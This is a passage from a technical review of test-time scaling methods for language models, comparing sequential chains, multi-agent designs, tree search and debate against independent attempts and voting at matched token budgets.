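Sharma and Chopra found the largest gap with Qwen3-235B on AIME 2025, where six chained attempts scored 76.7% and a vote over six independent attempts scored 30.0%. On GPQA Diamond, Kimi-K2 gained only about one point from chaining six attempts. Averaged over all the AIME settings, chaining led by about 32 points for the two Qwen models, 12 for Kimi-K2 and 8 for the gpt-oss models.

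The length limit could explain much of this. Competition problems often need long solutions, and gpt-oss-20b sometimes ran out of tokens even under the much higher limit that Hariri and colleagues set. An independent solver that reaches 4,096 tokens without an answer has no vote. In a chain, the next prompt begins "Wait, continue your analysis", so the solver can continue the unfinished work. Six chained attempts then work like one chain of thought of up to 24,576 tokens, so the comparison is between one long attempt and six that are too short.

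More independent attempts wouldn't fix that problem, and they didn't raise accuracy. Qwen3-235B scored 43.3% on AIME 2024 with three attempts and 40.0% with six or nine. Sharma and Chopra don't report how many attempts reached the limit, so this explanation is an inference. They also ran Qwen3-30B on GPQA with total budgets from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens per question, and the chains led by 6.6 to 8.9 points at every budget. But even 16,000 tokens, split among several attempts, leaves each one short.

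The study has two less important problems. The matched budget leaves out the tokens that a chained solver reads. If each of six attempts fills its limit and reads all the earlier ones, the solver reads 61,440 tokens on top of the 24,576 it writes. That total would cover 21 independent attempts, but Qwen3-235B gained so little from extra attempts that the correction would probably not have closed the gap. Some figures also conflict. For gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2024, six chained attempts score 66.7% in the main comparison, but in the separate comparison of seven voting rules, no rule scores above 56.7%, which is what independent attempts scored.

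Gu and colleagues gave their solvers far more room, so unfinished attempts should have been less common. They tested three explanations for why chains still did worse.

Taking a vote over a chain's attempts brought no improvement on AIME, although the lack of a vote was an obvious possible reason for the gap between the chains and the independent solvers, which had one. An ideal selector, which picked a correct answer whenever there was one, left the gap unchanged or widened it. On programming problems, selecting the program that passed the most tests recovered some early correct answers that later attempts had spoiled, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

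Longer prompts were another possible cause, so the researchers put up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code in front of each programming problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62.2% of the problems in a single attempt without the extra text and 63.2% with the full 32,000 tokens, so prompt length alone was not the cause.

The evidence pointed instead to reduced exploration. Chained solutions resembled each other more than independent ones did, according to two models that measure text similarity. On one AIME problem whose correct answer was 735, Qwen3-14B answered 147 twice in a row, with nearly the same argument and wording. Qwen3-14B also showed attention patterns consistent with copying earlier text, whether the earlier answers were right or wrong.

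When solvers received the errors from all the tests as feedback, including tests that are normally hidden, chained attempts caught up with independent ones for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but not for the 7-billion-parameter one.

However, a chain might fail because the solver copies its old approach or because it stops thinking too soon, and these causes are hard to separate. Gemini 2.5 Flash used far fewer thinking tokens when given an earlier solution, and later attempts averaged under 2,000 when all the earlier programs were included. Because Gu and colleagues matched the number of solutions, the chains used less computation than the independent solvers. A comparison at equal tokens actually used would help separate the two causes.

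The two studies are consistent if a chain helps a solver finish interrupted work but makes it less likely to reconsider finished work. The formula for revision supports this explanation. Continuing an unfinished attempt can only help, because there is no right answer yet to lose. Once a solver has a complete answer, another attempt can just as well repeat a mistake or introduce one.

*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) measures how quickly solvers get stuck. It defines an attractor as a minimal set of answers that a chain of successive answers tends to enter and is then unlikely to leave. The researchers found attractors by grouping answers with similar text and estimating how often a chain moved from one group to another. Across 27 combinations of method, model and test, an average of 53.8% of chains entered an attractor within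 their first four steps. Getting stuck is harmless if the answers in the attractor are right, but among pairs of chains on the same question that both ended in attractors, 15.4% had one attractor with only wrong answers and one that contained a right answer.

Switching models at random between steps helped solvers escape attractors. On 400 olympiad questions, 57.1% of Self-Refine chains entered an attractor within four steps when gpt-oss-120b worked alone, compared with 33.4% when two weaker models were mixed in. Across the experiments, mixed chains found a right answer on 3.3 percentage points more questions than the same number of independent attempts by the same models. This result counts right answers that appeared at any step, so a user would need a verifier to benefit. Mixing also made solvers more likely to abandon right answers, and in the tests of simple mixtures, the strong model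 alone gave the most accurate final answers.

### One chain of thought against five multi-agent designs

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela compared one chain of thought with five ways of dividing the same thinking budget among several agents. They used multi-hop questions, which require a chain of facts, such as a film's director, then that person's birthplace, then the river that runs through it. The questions came from FRAMES and from the MuSiQue questions that require four such steps. The agents had no search tools. The models were Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

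The budget covered only thinking tokens, not prompts or final answers. In the sequential design, a planner split the question into steps and each agent passed its result to the next. The subtask design ran separate parts of the question in parallel. The roles design gave the full question to two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic. In the debate, two agents answered and then criticised each other's answers. In the ensemble, independent solvers sent their answers to a judge. The table gives average accuracy over the eight combinations of model and test. It includes a single solver prompted to consider different interpretations before answering.

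| Design | 100 thinking tokens | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| One chain, prompted to analyse first | 33.7% | 39.7% | 42.4% |
| Sequential steps | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Parallel subtasks | 32.2% | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Roles | 36.3% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Ensemble with a judge | 28.0% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

The single chain led most clearly with a budget of 1,000 tokens. By 10,000 tokens, the roles, debate and ensemble designs had nearly caught up. The averages also had exceptions. For example, with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue at 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0%, compared with 41.9% for the single chain and 45.5% for the chain with the longer prompt.

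At a requested budget of 100 thinking tokens, most multi-agent designs beat the single chain, but part of that result comes from poor budget control. On FRAMES, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.8% with a single chain, which used about 84 thinking tokens, and 65.4% with sequential agents, which used about 281.

Exceeding the token budget can't explain every reversal. The researchers could hold the DeepSeek model to 100 thinking tokens, yet it scored 42.7% on FRAMES with roles and 36.5% with one chain. A likely reason is that the four agents can do some of their reasoning in the answers they write for the aggregator, which don't count toward the budget.

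Gemini's reported thinking-token counts raise further doubts. On MuSiQue, with a requested budget of 10,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash reportedly used an average of 1,687 tokens for a single chain, but the visible reasoning was only 251 words, or about 359 tokens. The rest may be thinking that Google does not display. Visible reasoning hardly grew when the budget rose from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, while sequential agents produced more of it because each call added some.

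When the token budget is large, a single chain leaves most of it unused. With 10,000 tokens available on FRAMES, Qwen3-30B-A3B used an average of 1,307 in a single chain and 5,571 in the ensemble. Both scored 26.3%, so the single chain was much more efficient. But the result doesn't show how well one solver would do if it thought for all 10,000 tokens, and forcing it to continue might not help. Yang and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which extending a single chain eventually did worse than parallel sampling with the same budget.

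The choice of questions also limits what the result shows, because neither longer thinking nor more agents will supply a fact the model does not know, such as a birthplace. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B with 1,000 tokens, the single chain and the sequential agents both failed on about 60% to 70% of the MuSiQue questions. In those cases, the right answer almost never appeared in their reasoning.

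### Does passing messages always lose information?

Tran and Kiela also argue from information theory that a single solver should do at least as well as a multi-agent system. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything in the single solver's context, and *M* the messages that agents pass on. Mutual information, written *I*(*Y*; *C*), measures how much knowing *C* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. If the agents produce *M* from *C* alone, perhaps with some randomness unrelated to the answer, then

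*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*).

This is the data-processing inequality. A summary of a document cannot contain more information about the answer than the document does.

The same holds for the lowest possible error rate. A solver with *C* could produce *M* as the agents do and then apply the best possible rule for guessing *Y* from *M*, so it would make errors no more often than a solver that sees only *M*. It might do better by using details that the messages leave out.

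The inequality is correct, and handing work from one solver to another can lose information. A solver that reads a 500-token summary of a peer's 10,000-token chain of thought can't recover everything in the original. Whether this loss favours one solver over several depends on what *C* contains.

With parallel solvers, no single context contains everything. Let *C*₁ be the context of one solver after it has worked for a while, and let *M*₂ be a message from another solver that worked separately. The message comes from the second solver's context, which includes different random draws and possibly different tool results. The first solver then has both *C*₁ and *M*₂, and

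*I*(*Y*; *C*₁, *M*₂) = *I*(*Y*; *C*₁) + *I*(*Y*; *M*₂ | *C*₁).

The last term is the information the message adds to what the first solver already has. It can't be negative, and it can be large if the second solver opened a file or tried a move in a game that the first did not. Tran and Kiela's inequality doesn't rule out this gain, because it compares the message with the context that produced it.

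The argument has a different problem in mathematics. A question about number bases already determines its answer, so a predictor with unlimited computing power needs neither a chain of thought nor a message. A real solver that has answered 21 could still benefit from a peer's list of the divisors of 56, because the peer has done a calculation that the solver missed. The inequality compares the best possible predictors and does not account for the work needed to reach an answer.

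The proof also does not account for the token budget. A single solver could extend its own context with the tokens that a second solver would have used. That longer context and the combination of *C*₁ with *M*₂ would contain different random draws, and neither comes from processing the other. Experiments are needed to determine which one leads to the right answer more often.

Tran and Kiela recognise that models use their contexts imperfectly, so they tested what happens when a context gets worse. They gave Qwen3-30B-A3B a budget of 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue and corrupted its reasoning before it wrote its answer. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, one chain scored 24.3% and sequential agents scored 21.7%. When they replaced 70%, the agents scored higher, with 22.5% against 20.0%. Adding up to 30 irrelevant sentences did not remove the single chain's advantage.

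The agents couldn't gather new information on any of these questions. With tools, each parallel solver can find results that the others lack, so a fair comparison would have to give the single solver as many actions and tokens as the whole team.

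## How does tree search compare with parallel attempts?

Tree search beats parallel attempts when there is a reliable score for deciding which partial solutions to continue. In mathematics, this score usually comes from another language model. With that kind of score and equal token budgets, ordinary tree search does slightly worse than choosing the best of several independent solutions, while a version that takes its budget into account does slightly better. Gains are larger on programming and computer-use tasks, where the solver can run a program or see the result of a click, but most of those comparisons gave tree search more time or tokens than parallel attempts.

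### The search loop

The controller in a tree search repeatedly chooses a partial solution, called a node, has the model extend it, gets the new steps scored, and updates its records.

Tree of Thoughts (Yao and colleagues, 2023), an early version of tree search, had the model both propose steps and score them. One of its search orders was breadth-first, which extends every partial solution by one step before going deeper. Keeping every branch soon becomes impractical, because with six continuations at each step, a ten-step solution has about 60 million possible paths. Beam search therefore keeps only the few highest-scoring partial solutions at each level and permanently discards the rest.

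Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which comes from game-playing programs, keeps every branch and can return to one it has neglected. The controller walks down from the question and at each fork takes the branch with the highest value of

*Q* + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*).

*Q* is the branch's average score so far, *n* is the number of visits to the branch, *N* is the number of visits to the fork, and *c* is a constant. The second term is an exploration bonus that grows while the controller visits other branches. At the bottom of the tree, the model adds new steps and, in many versions, finishes a trial solution. The controller then includes the resulting score in the average of every node on the path.

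A wrong score can misdirect this search for a long time. In the number-base problem, suppose one branch uses algebra and another tests bases one at a time. The scorer gives the testing branch an average of 0.8, because it has already found the base 21, and gives the algebra branch only 0.3. After ten visits, eight have gone to testing and two to algebra. With *c* at 0.5, testing has a value of 1.07 and algebra 0.84, so the controller chooses testing again. If the averages stay the same, it makes 25 more visits to the testing branch before it returns to algebra. At 1,000 tokens a visit, a budget of 30,000 tokens would run out before then. Raising *c* to 1.4 would send the next visit to algebra, but that setting wastes visits on bad branches when the scorer is right. Independent solvers don't use a scorer, so each tries algebra as often as the model normally would.

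Tree search lies between isolated attempts and direct communication, because the controller uses the score of one branch to guide work on others. When a branch scores low, the controller allocates more tokens to neighbouring branches, but the model works on those without the failed attempt in its context. Some newer systems also pass text between branches, which brings them closer to communication.

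### Mathematics with a learned scorer

Reports of large gains from tree search often use a weak baseline. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports typical gains from MCTS of 10% to 40% in mathematics and programming over a single attempt with greedy decoding. Comparing tree search with several independent attempts is more useful.

Tree search needed an accurate scorer to beat parallel attempts in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (2024). Chen, White and colleagues controlled the accuracy by building artificial scorers from the answer key and reversing a chosen share of their scores. The parallel baseline drew several complete programs and returned the one with the highest score. On grade-school mathematics and database queries, tree search did worse than this baseline when the scorer was right at most 80% of the time, and began to beat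 it at about 90%. Tree search also took at least 10 to 20 times as long, mainly because of the trial solutions.

On the harder set of database queries, self-correction solved 25 problems that tree search failed even with a perfect scorer. In 12 of them, the search chose the wrong partial program from several with the same score. Such ties can occur early, when no trial has succeeded and every step scores zero, leaving the search without guidance.

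Chen and colleagues used CodeLlama-13B, a weak model by current standards, so the 90% threshold may not apply to other models. A later study, *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025), also found no advantage for search. It tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a specialised mathematics model, on 23 sets of problems, with a separately trained model to score its steps. In best-of-eight, this scorer chose among eight independent solutions.

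| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over eight solutions | 71.4% | 82 million |
| Best-of-eight, chosen by the scorer | 72.7% | 82 million |
| Beam search, keeping four branches | 71.9% | 210 million |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 894 million |
| Always extending the highest-scoring node | 46.0% | 652 million |

MCTS used about 11 times as many tokens as best-of-eight but had a lower average score. The deficit comes from one test, the science and mathematics part of MMLU, where MCTS scored 31.7% and best-of-eight scored 74.0%. Without that test, MCTS averages 73.0% and best-of-eight 72.6%, which is still too small a gain to justify the extra tokens.

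Cinquin and colleagues traced the problem to the scorer. Near the end of a solution, its scores correlated at about 0.5 with whether the final answer was correct, but ten steps earlier the correlation was only about 0.37. Best-of-eight used the scorer only on finished solutions, where it was most reliable. The method in the last row used it at every step and reached a final answer on only 53% of the problems.

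These searches did not have to keep to a token limit. Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026), in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, gave every method the same 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 output tokens per problem. Standard MCTS explores in the same way however much of its budget remains, so it may open new branches that it can't afford to finish. Their budget-guided version multiplies the exploration bonus by ρ, the share of the budget still unspent, and increasingly favours deeper nodes as ρ falls. It also gives the option of opening a new branch a score of

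μ + ρσ²,

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the scores of the existing branches at that fork. Early on, disagreement among those branches encourages the controller to open another. Near the end, it hardly matters.

The table gives accuracy averaged over the three budgets. Repeated sampling here means independent solutions with the same learned scorer choosing the answer.

| Model and test | Repeated sampling | Standard MCTS | Budget-guided MCTS |
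|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, hardest MATH500 problems | 42.7% | 39.0% | 43.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 and 2025 | 4.8% | 6.7% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hardest MATH500 problems | 66.6% | 64.5% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME | 16.7% | 16.3% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, hardest MATH500 problems | 76.5% | 75.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME | 28.5% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

Repeated sampling beat standard MCTS in five of the six rows. The budget-guided version of MCTS led in all six. However, the two AIME contests have only 60 problems together, so its gains there range from about half a problem to a little over two. The budget doesn't count the tokens that the model and the scorer read. The researchers also turned off Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode because it would have used up much of the budget, so the results may not hold for models that think at length before answering.

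The same study's physics test scored partial solutions with an answer key, which a user would not have. The model finished each partial solution five times, and the score was the share of those completions that matched the reference answer. With this scoring, even standard MCTS averaged 23.7% with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 14.7% for repeated sampling. The trial completions also did not count toward the budget, which covered only the steps that the model added to the tree.

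With a small token budget, a tree search may not finish any solution. In *Beyond Fixed Budgets* (2026), Mahila, Maurya and colleagues ran a version of MCTS on MATH500 with Llama-3.1-8B. With 3,000 tokens per problem, it reached no answer on 74% of the problems, and with 10,000, it reached none on 31%. A second method saved tokens by merging branches with similar reasoning, but it ran out of branches to extend and used about 2,000 tokens per problem whether the limit was 3,000 or 10,000.

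### Going wider or deeper with test results

In programming, the scorer has firmer evidence because each attempt can be run against tests. Misaki, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Wider or Deeper?*, built a search in which every node is a complete program and each child revises its parent using the test results. At each node, the controller can go wider by making a new attempt or deeper by revising an existing one. It estimates a probability distribution of scores for each option, draws a random score from each, and takes the option with the highest draw. An option with few results has a wide distribution, so it is still chosen sometimes.

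The experiments on competitive programming problems used public tests to score nodes and hidden tests to check whether the final program was correct. With GPT-4o and 128 calls to the model, every version of this adaptive search outperformed both repeated sampling and standard MCTS. With DeepSeek-V3, the methods performed about equally until the budget passed 64 calls. Giving each method the same number of calls somewhat favours the search, because its revision prompts include earlier programs and their test results, which makes them longer than prompts for fresh attempts.

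The advantage disappeared when a learned scorer replaced the tests. Miyamoto and colleagues ran one version of the adaptive search on the hardest MATH500 problems with 30,000 tokens per problem. Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.3% with the search and 45.0% with repeated sampling. They suggest that the method needs richer feedback and a larger budget.

### Computer use and research with tools

An agent operating a computer sees the result of every action, so a search can abandon a bad sequence of clicks and go back to an earlier state. *Agent Alpha* (Tang, Chen and Lan, 2026) used MCTS this way on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop software. At each node the model proposed up to five actions, and the search ran for up to 20 rounds. The baseline, Agent S3, made three complete attempts and chose the best. Both used GPT-5-mini.

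Agent Alpha completed 64.3% of the tasks and Agent S3 completed 54.3%. On the tasks they completed, Agent Alpha took an average of 1,117 seconds and Agent S3 took 313. If time grows in proportion to the number of attempts, Agent S3 could have made three or four attempts in the time Agent Alpha's search took. The paper claims an advantage at equivalent compute, but these results don't establish one. Its headline comparison, 77.3% for Agent Alpha against 72.6% for Agent S3 with ten attempts, used different models for the two systems.

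Agent Alpha's result also depended heavily on how it scored actions and branches. Its scorer compares all the actions proposed at a node side by side, and success fell to 58.0% when it rated each action separately. Agent Alpha judges a branch by the best score found anywhere below it, since the task needs only one successful path. When it used the usual average instead, success fell to 45.4%, well below the best-of-three system.

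TreeFlex, which Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) developed at Meta, does not use numerical scores. A single model alternates between two roles. In the first, it reads a short summary of every node, picks a node to resume and writes an instruction for what to do there. In the second, it carries out the instruction, seeing only the path to that node. The instruction can draw on what other branches found, so the system passes text between branches as well as shifting search effort among them.

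Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to work this way and tested it on 150 research questions that require evidence from several documents. One TreeFlex run answered 48.8% correctly. A vote over five runs of an ordinary agent, trained from the same model, scored 44.0% with a similar number of searches and document reads. The five runs together wrote about 4,100 tokens, compared with about 5,700 for TreeFlex. Eight ordinary runs together wrote about 6,600 tokens and made more retrieval calls than TreeFlex, and their vote scored 44.8%. TreeFlex therefore scored higher even when the ordinary agent wrote at least as many tokens or made a similar number of retrieval calls, although neither measure counts the tokens read.

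The ordinary agent's eight runs kept opening the same documents. Together they opened an average of only 5.3 different documents per question and read no more of the relevant ones than a single TreeFlex run. Even so, at least one of the eight runs was right on 56.0% of the questions, so they would have beaten a single TreeFlex run if a verifier had picked out the correct answers.

The results were similar on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. TreeFlex resolved 54.9% in one run of about 29 minutes. FoldAgent, which hands side tasks to temporary branches and keeps only their reports, resolved 43.3% in about 6 minutes. At least one of three FoldAgent runs succeeded on 57.8% of the issues, and the three runs took about 19 minutes in total. But choosing the successful run requires the benchmark's hidden tests, and a developer would have to write tests of similar quality.

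### Controllers that choose what each worker reads

A controller can also decide how many solvers to start and which earlier results each may read, as in *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026). If a proof looks sound except for one unproved lemma, the controller can send the proof to several solvers to check the lemma, or start a fresh attempt without any of the earlier work. It first assesses progress, then proposes next steps, weighs them against the remaining budget, and sends out the chosen work.

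The main baseline for the four-stage controller was a simpler controller that read the whole history and chose each action in a single call. Both controllers could use the same workers and the same number of model calls. This was 100 calls on three reasoning benchmarks and 1,200 on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program that it can run but not inspect. The four-stage controller scored 3.6 to 4.2 points higher on each benchmark, averaged over GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

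The controllers had equal allowances but used different shares of them. On ProgramBench with GPT-5.5, the simple controller stopped after about 18% of its calls and scored 63.7%, while the four-stage controller scored 71.5%. Across the three models, the four-stage controller used roughly 89% to 101% of its allowance; it could exceed 100% because workers already running at the limit could finish. The simple controller could have continued, so the result shows that the four-stage controller finds more useful work to do, but it doesn't show a gain per call.

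With smaller budgets, the planning could lower the score. Opus 4.8 scored 56.6% with the four-stage controller and 62.7% with the simple one when each had 400 calls. With 1,200 calls, the four-stage controller scored higher, at 67.2% compared with 65.3%. None of the listed baselines is a vote or a best-of-*n* over independent attempts, so it remains unknown whether either controller would beat those at a matched budget.

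These controllers also depend on a scorer, because they must judge which earlier results to build on and which answer to submit. Dahal and colleagues compared ratings of correct and incorrect olympiad proofs in tests with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The workers' confidence in their own proofs ranked the correct proof higher only 55% of the time, barely better than chance, while the controller's verdicts did so 88% of the time. A correct proof also appeared in 20 percentage points more runs than with the simple controller.

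Submitting the right candidate was harder. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles with hidden rules for transforming coloured grids. In GPT-5.5 runs on it that contained a correct answer, the four-stage controller chose correctly 11 percentage points more often than a random pick from its final candidates, while the simple controller beat a random pick by 3 points. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on long multi-step problems, the simple controller chose slightly better than the four-stage one.

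## Does debate add anything beyond the vote?

Debate usually beats a single attempt, but it rarely beats a vote over the same number of independent answers. In the largest matched test, on 23 mostly small models, the two performed about equally well, although debate used 3.4 times as many tokens. A simple mathematical model shows why exchanging answers need not help, because solvers' accuracy stays the same on average if they only count their peers' answers. Debate can do better when solvers recognise good reasoning when they read it. Some experiments suggest they can, but the resulting gains over voting are small or uncertain.

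### The original procedure and its missing control

Du, Li and colleagues introduced the standard form of debate in 2023, in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Each solver read the others' previous answers in full and was asked to use them as additional information. Using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the researchers reported gains over a single solver on arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies. Later versions changed whose answers each solver read, gave the solvers different roles, or had one solver combine the answers.

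An experimenter cannot tell whether discussion helped by comparing debate with a single attempt, because the higher score could come from the vote, the chance to revise, or what the peers wrote. To separate these causes, the experimenter can compare debate with a vote over as many independent answers as the debate produced, with solvers who revise without seeing their peers' answers, or with solvers who see unrelated text instead.

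*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared nine versions of debate with a vote over the solvers' first answers, using five solvers and seven tests ranging from arithmetic to common sense. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single attempt averaged 72.1%, the vote 76.9% and the best version of debate 73.8%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. The vote averaged higher than debate with both models, even though every debate continued for at least two more rounds after the first answers.

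Debate beat the vote on some tests. On questions from professional medicine, for example, Qwen's vote scored 79.4% and all nine versions of debate scored between 80.5% and 81.6%. The largest difference, on arithmetic problems, favored the vote. Qwen's vote scored 99%, but when every solver read every other solver's answer, debate scored 76% after two rounds and 67% after three.

### A model in which discussion changes nothing on average

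Choi and colleagues explain these results with a model of how solvers update their beliefs. Each solver assigns a positive weight to every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. After each round, the solver adds one to an answer's weight for every solver that gave that answer, including itself.

Let *A* be a solver's total weight and *p* its probability of answering correctly. If it sees *n* answers and *c* of them are right, its new probability is

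*p*′ = (*Ap* + *c*) / (*A* + *n*).

If all the solvers share the same *p*, then on average *np* of the answers are right. Replacing *c* with *np* gives an expected new value of (*Ap* + *np*) / (*A* + *n*), which equals *p*. This makes *p* a martingale, meaning its expected next value always equals its present value. Individual debates may drift towards or away from the right answer, but these changes cancel out on average.

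If three identical solvers work on the earlier number-base problem, each with a weight of 3 on the right answer, 70, and 2 on the wrong answer, 21, then each answers 70 with probability 60%. The table shows the effect of one exchange.

| Solvers that first answer 70 | Chance of this | Probability of answering 70 next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 62.5% |
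| 3 | 21.6% | 75.0% |

The probabilities in the last column, weighted by how likely each case is, average exactly 60%. The vote's accuracy falls slightly, from 64.8% over the three first answers to 64.2% after the exchange, because all three solvers have now seen the same lucky or unlucky set of answers. The solvers wrote six answers in all, and a vote over six independent answers, with ties broken at random, would be right 68.3% of the time.

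In the model, solvers start with the same beliefs, every answer counts equally, and the reasoning behind an answer has no effect. Real solvers can depart from these assumptions in ways that help debate beat a vote, but not every departure does.

Suppose each solver adopts the majority answer instead of shifting towards it in proportion. Each solver's accuracy then rises to that of the first vote, but a second vote can only return the same answer. Debate would beat a single attempt and tie with voting, which is close to what most experiments have found. Solvers can therefore correct more answers than they spoil without checking anything. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) found that debate corrected 7.6% of individual answers and spoiled 4.0%. This doesn't fit the martingale model, which predicts equal numbers, but solvers that merely followed a usually correct majority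 could produce the same pattern.

To beat the vote, solvers need to give right answers more weight than the number of solvers holding them would justify. *When Debate Helps* adds this to the model as extra weight for the evidence a solver finds in its peers' reasoning. This raises the probability of the right answer only if that answer's share of the extra weight is greater than the probability it already had. For example, a solver that puts 70% of the extra weight on the right answer improves if it initially gave that answer a 40% probability, but gets worse if it gave it 80%. Imperfect checking can therefore help when a minority holds the right answer and still do harm on questions that the solvers mostly get right.

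The same study tested whether solvers respond to their peers' reasoning as well as to how many peers give an answer. The researchers took questions on which a team had produced both right and wrong answers, and showed a solver a peer's reasoning with every stated answer removed. Correct reasoning raised the log-odds of the right answer by 2.0 to 5.5 more than wrong reasoning of the same length, depending on the model and test. Even at 2.0, the odds were about seven times higher after correct reasoning than after wrong reasoning. Solvers can therefore tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent, which the martingale model leaves out. Matched tests are needed to determine whether they do so well enough to justify the extra computation debate requires.

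### Debate against nine votes

Ferreira and colleagues ran debates of three solvers and three rounds with each of 23 open models, and compared each debate with a vote over nine independent answers from the same model. The largest model had 109 billion parameters and the rest had 35 billion or fewer. The table gives the average accuracy across the models.

| Test | One solver | Debate | Vote over nine |
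|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.1% | 54.3% | 54.9% |

Debate gained 3 to 7 points over one solver wherever there was room to improve, but the vote gained about as much. The only clear difference between them was on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, where the vote led by 2.3 points. Solvers wrote about the same number of tokens under both methods, but debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as the vote when those they read are included. Debate also took 1.6 times as long. With the same total tokens as debate, the vote could have had about 30 answers instead of nine, though shared errors would have limited the benefit. The result agrees with Nguyen and colleagues' comparison across 980 settings.

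Most of the benefit came from the first exchange. Across ten teams of mixed models, voting over three initial answers averaged 84.6%. One exchange raised the average to 87.2%, and it stayed between 87.0% and 87.5% with up to three more.

The study also shows that a token limit can change the result of such a comparison. Some reasoning models wrote so much that the debate overflowed their context windows, and they returned empty answers in the last round. Debate appeared to be 1.8 points worse than voting until the researchers set the window to 131,000 tokens, which cut the difference to less than 0.1 points.

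A token limit set by mistake favoured debate on GPQA Diamond. Eight reasoning models had only 4,096 tokens for thinking, and many independent solvers ran out before reaching an answer. Debating solvers could start from their peers' answers and finish sooner. Debate appeared to lead by 3.2 points, but it was 0.6 points behind when the models had 40,960 tokens.

The three Qwen3.5 models may be an exception to the overall tie. On GSM8K, debate beat the vote by 4 to 7 points with each of them. But the vote scored 2 to 3 points below a single solver with these models, which is odd for a vote over nine answers and may mean that some answers were cut short.

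### Debate against unrelated text and solitary revision

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested whether the peers' messages themselves help. Teams of ten solvers answered, revised twice and then voted. In the debate, each solver read its nine peers' work before revising. In one control, solvers read other solvers' work on unrelated problems, and in the other, each saw only its own previous answer. GSM-Hard is a version of GSM8K with larger and less common numbers, and MMLU-Hard combines five difficult subjects, including college physics and formal logic.

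| Test and model | Debate | Unrelated text | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |

Debate scored below solitary revision in all six rows. The gap between it and the better control was statistically significant for Qwen and Ministral but not for Llama. Unrelated solutions did surprisingly well, perhaps because they still showed useful calculations or the required format. The main results don't include a vote over first answers, so the study measures the value of the peers' messages but not whether debate beats plain voting. Debate also had a larger token budget, so matching the budgets would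 probably have made it look worse.

The solvers in this study could write only 350 tokens per answer on GSM-Hard and 1,024 on MMLU-Hard. This left little room for the original reasoning or the checking. Qwen was tested on 1,017 GSM-Hard problems, but every other row is based on 100 questions.

### Wins and losses that cancel

Methods can tie on average but differ on many individual questions. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, compared a single greedy answer, a vote over three samples and a debate between two solvers with a moderator. Each method could generate at most 960 tokens per question.

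| Test and model | One answer | Vote over three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% |
| MuSiQue, Ministral-3-8B | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 81.3% | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| GSM8K, Ministral-3-8B | 90.7% | 74.7% | 79.3% |

Debate ranked first only for Llama on MuSiQue, where it corrected 47 answers that the vote got wrong and missed 37 that the vote got right, a net gain of ten questions out of 300. Both methods had the same token limit, but the median debate on MuSiQue used 422 to 518 tokens, depending on the model, while the median vote used 26 to 117. On GSM8K, each debater had only 192 tokens for its first solution, which may explain some of Llama's poor result. Hu and colleagues suspect that the temperature was too high for Ministral's vote, which scored 16 points below its single greedy answer.

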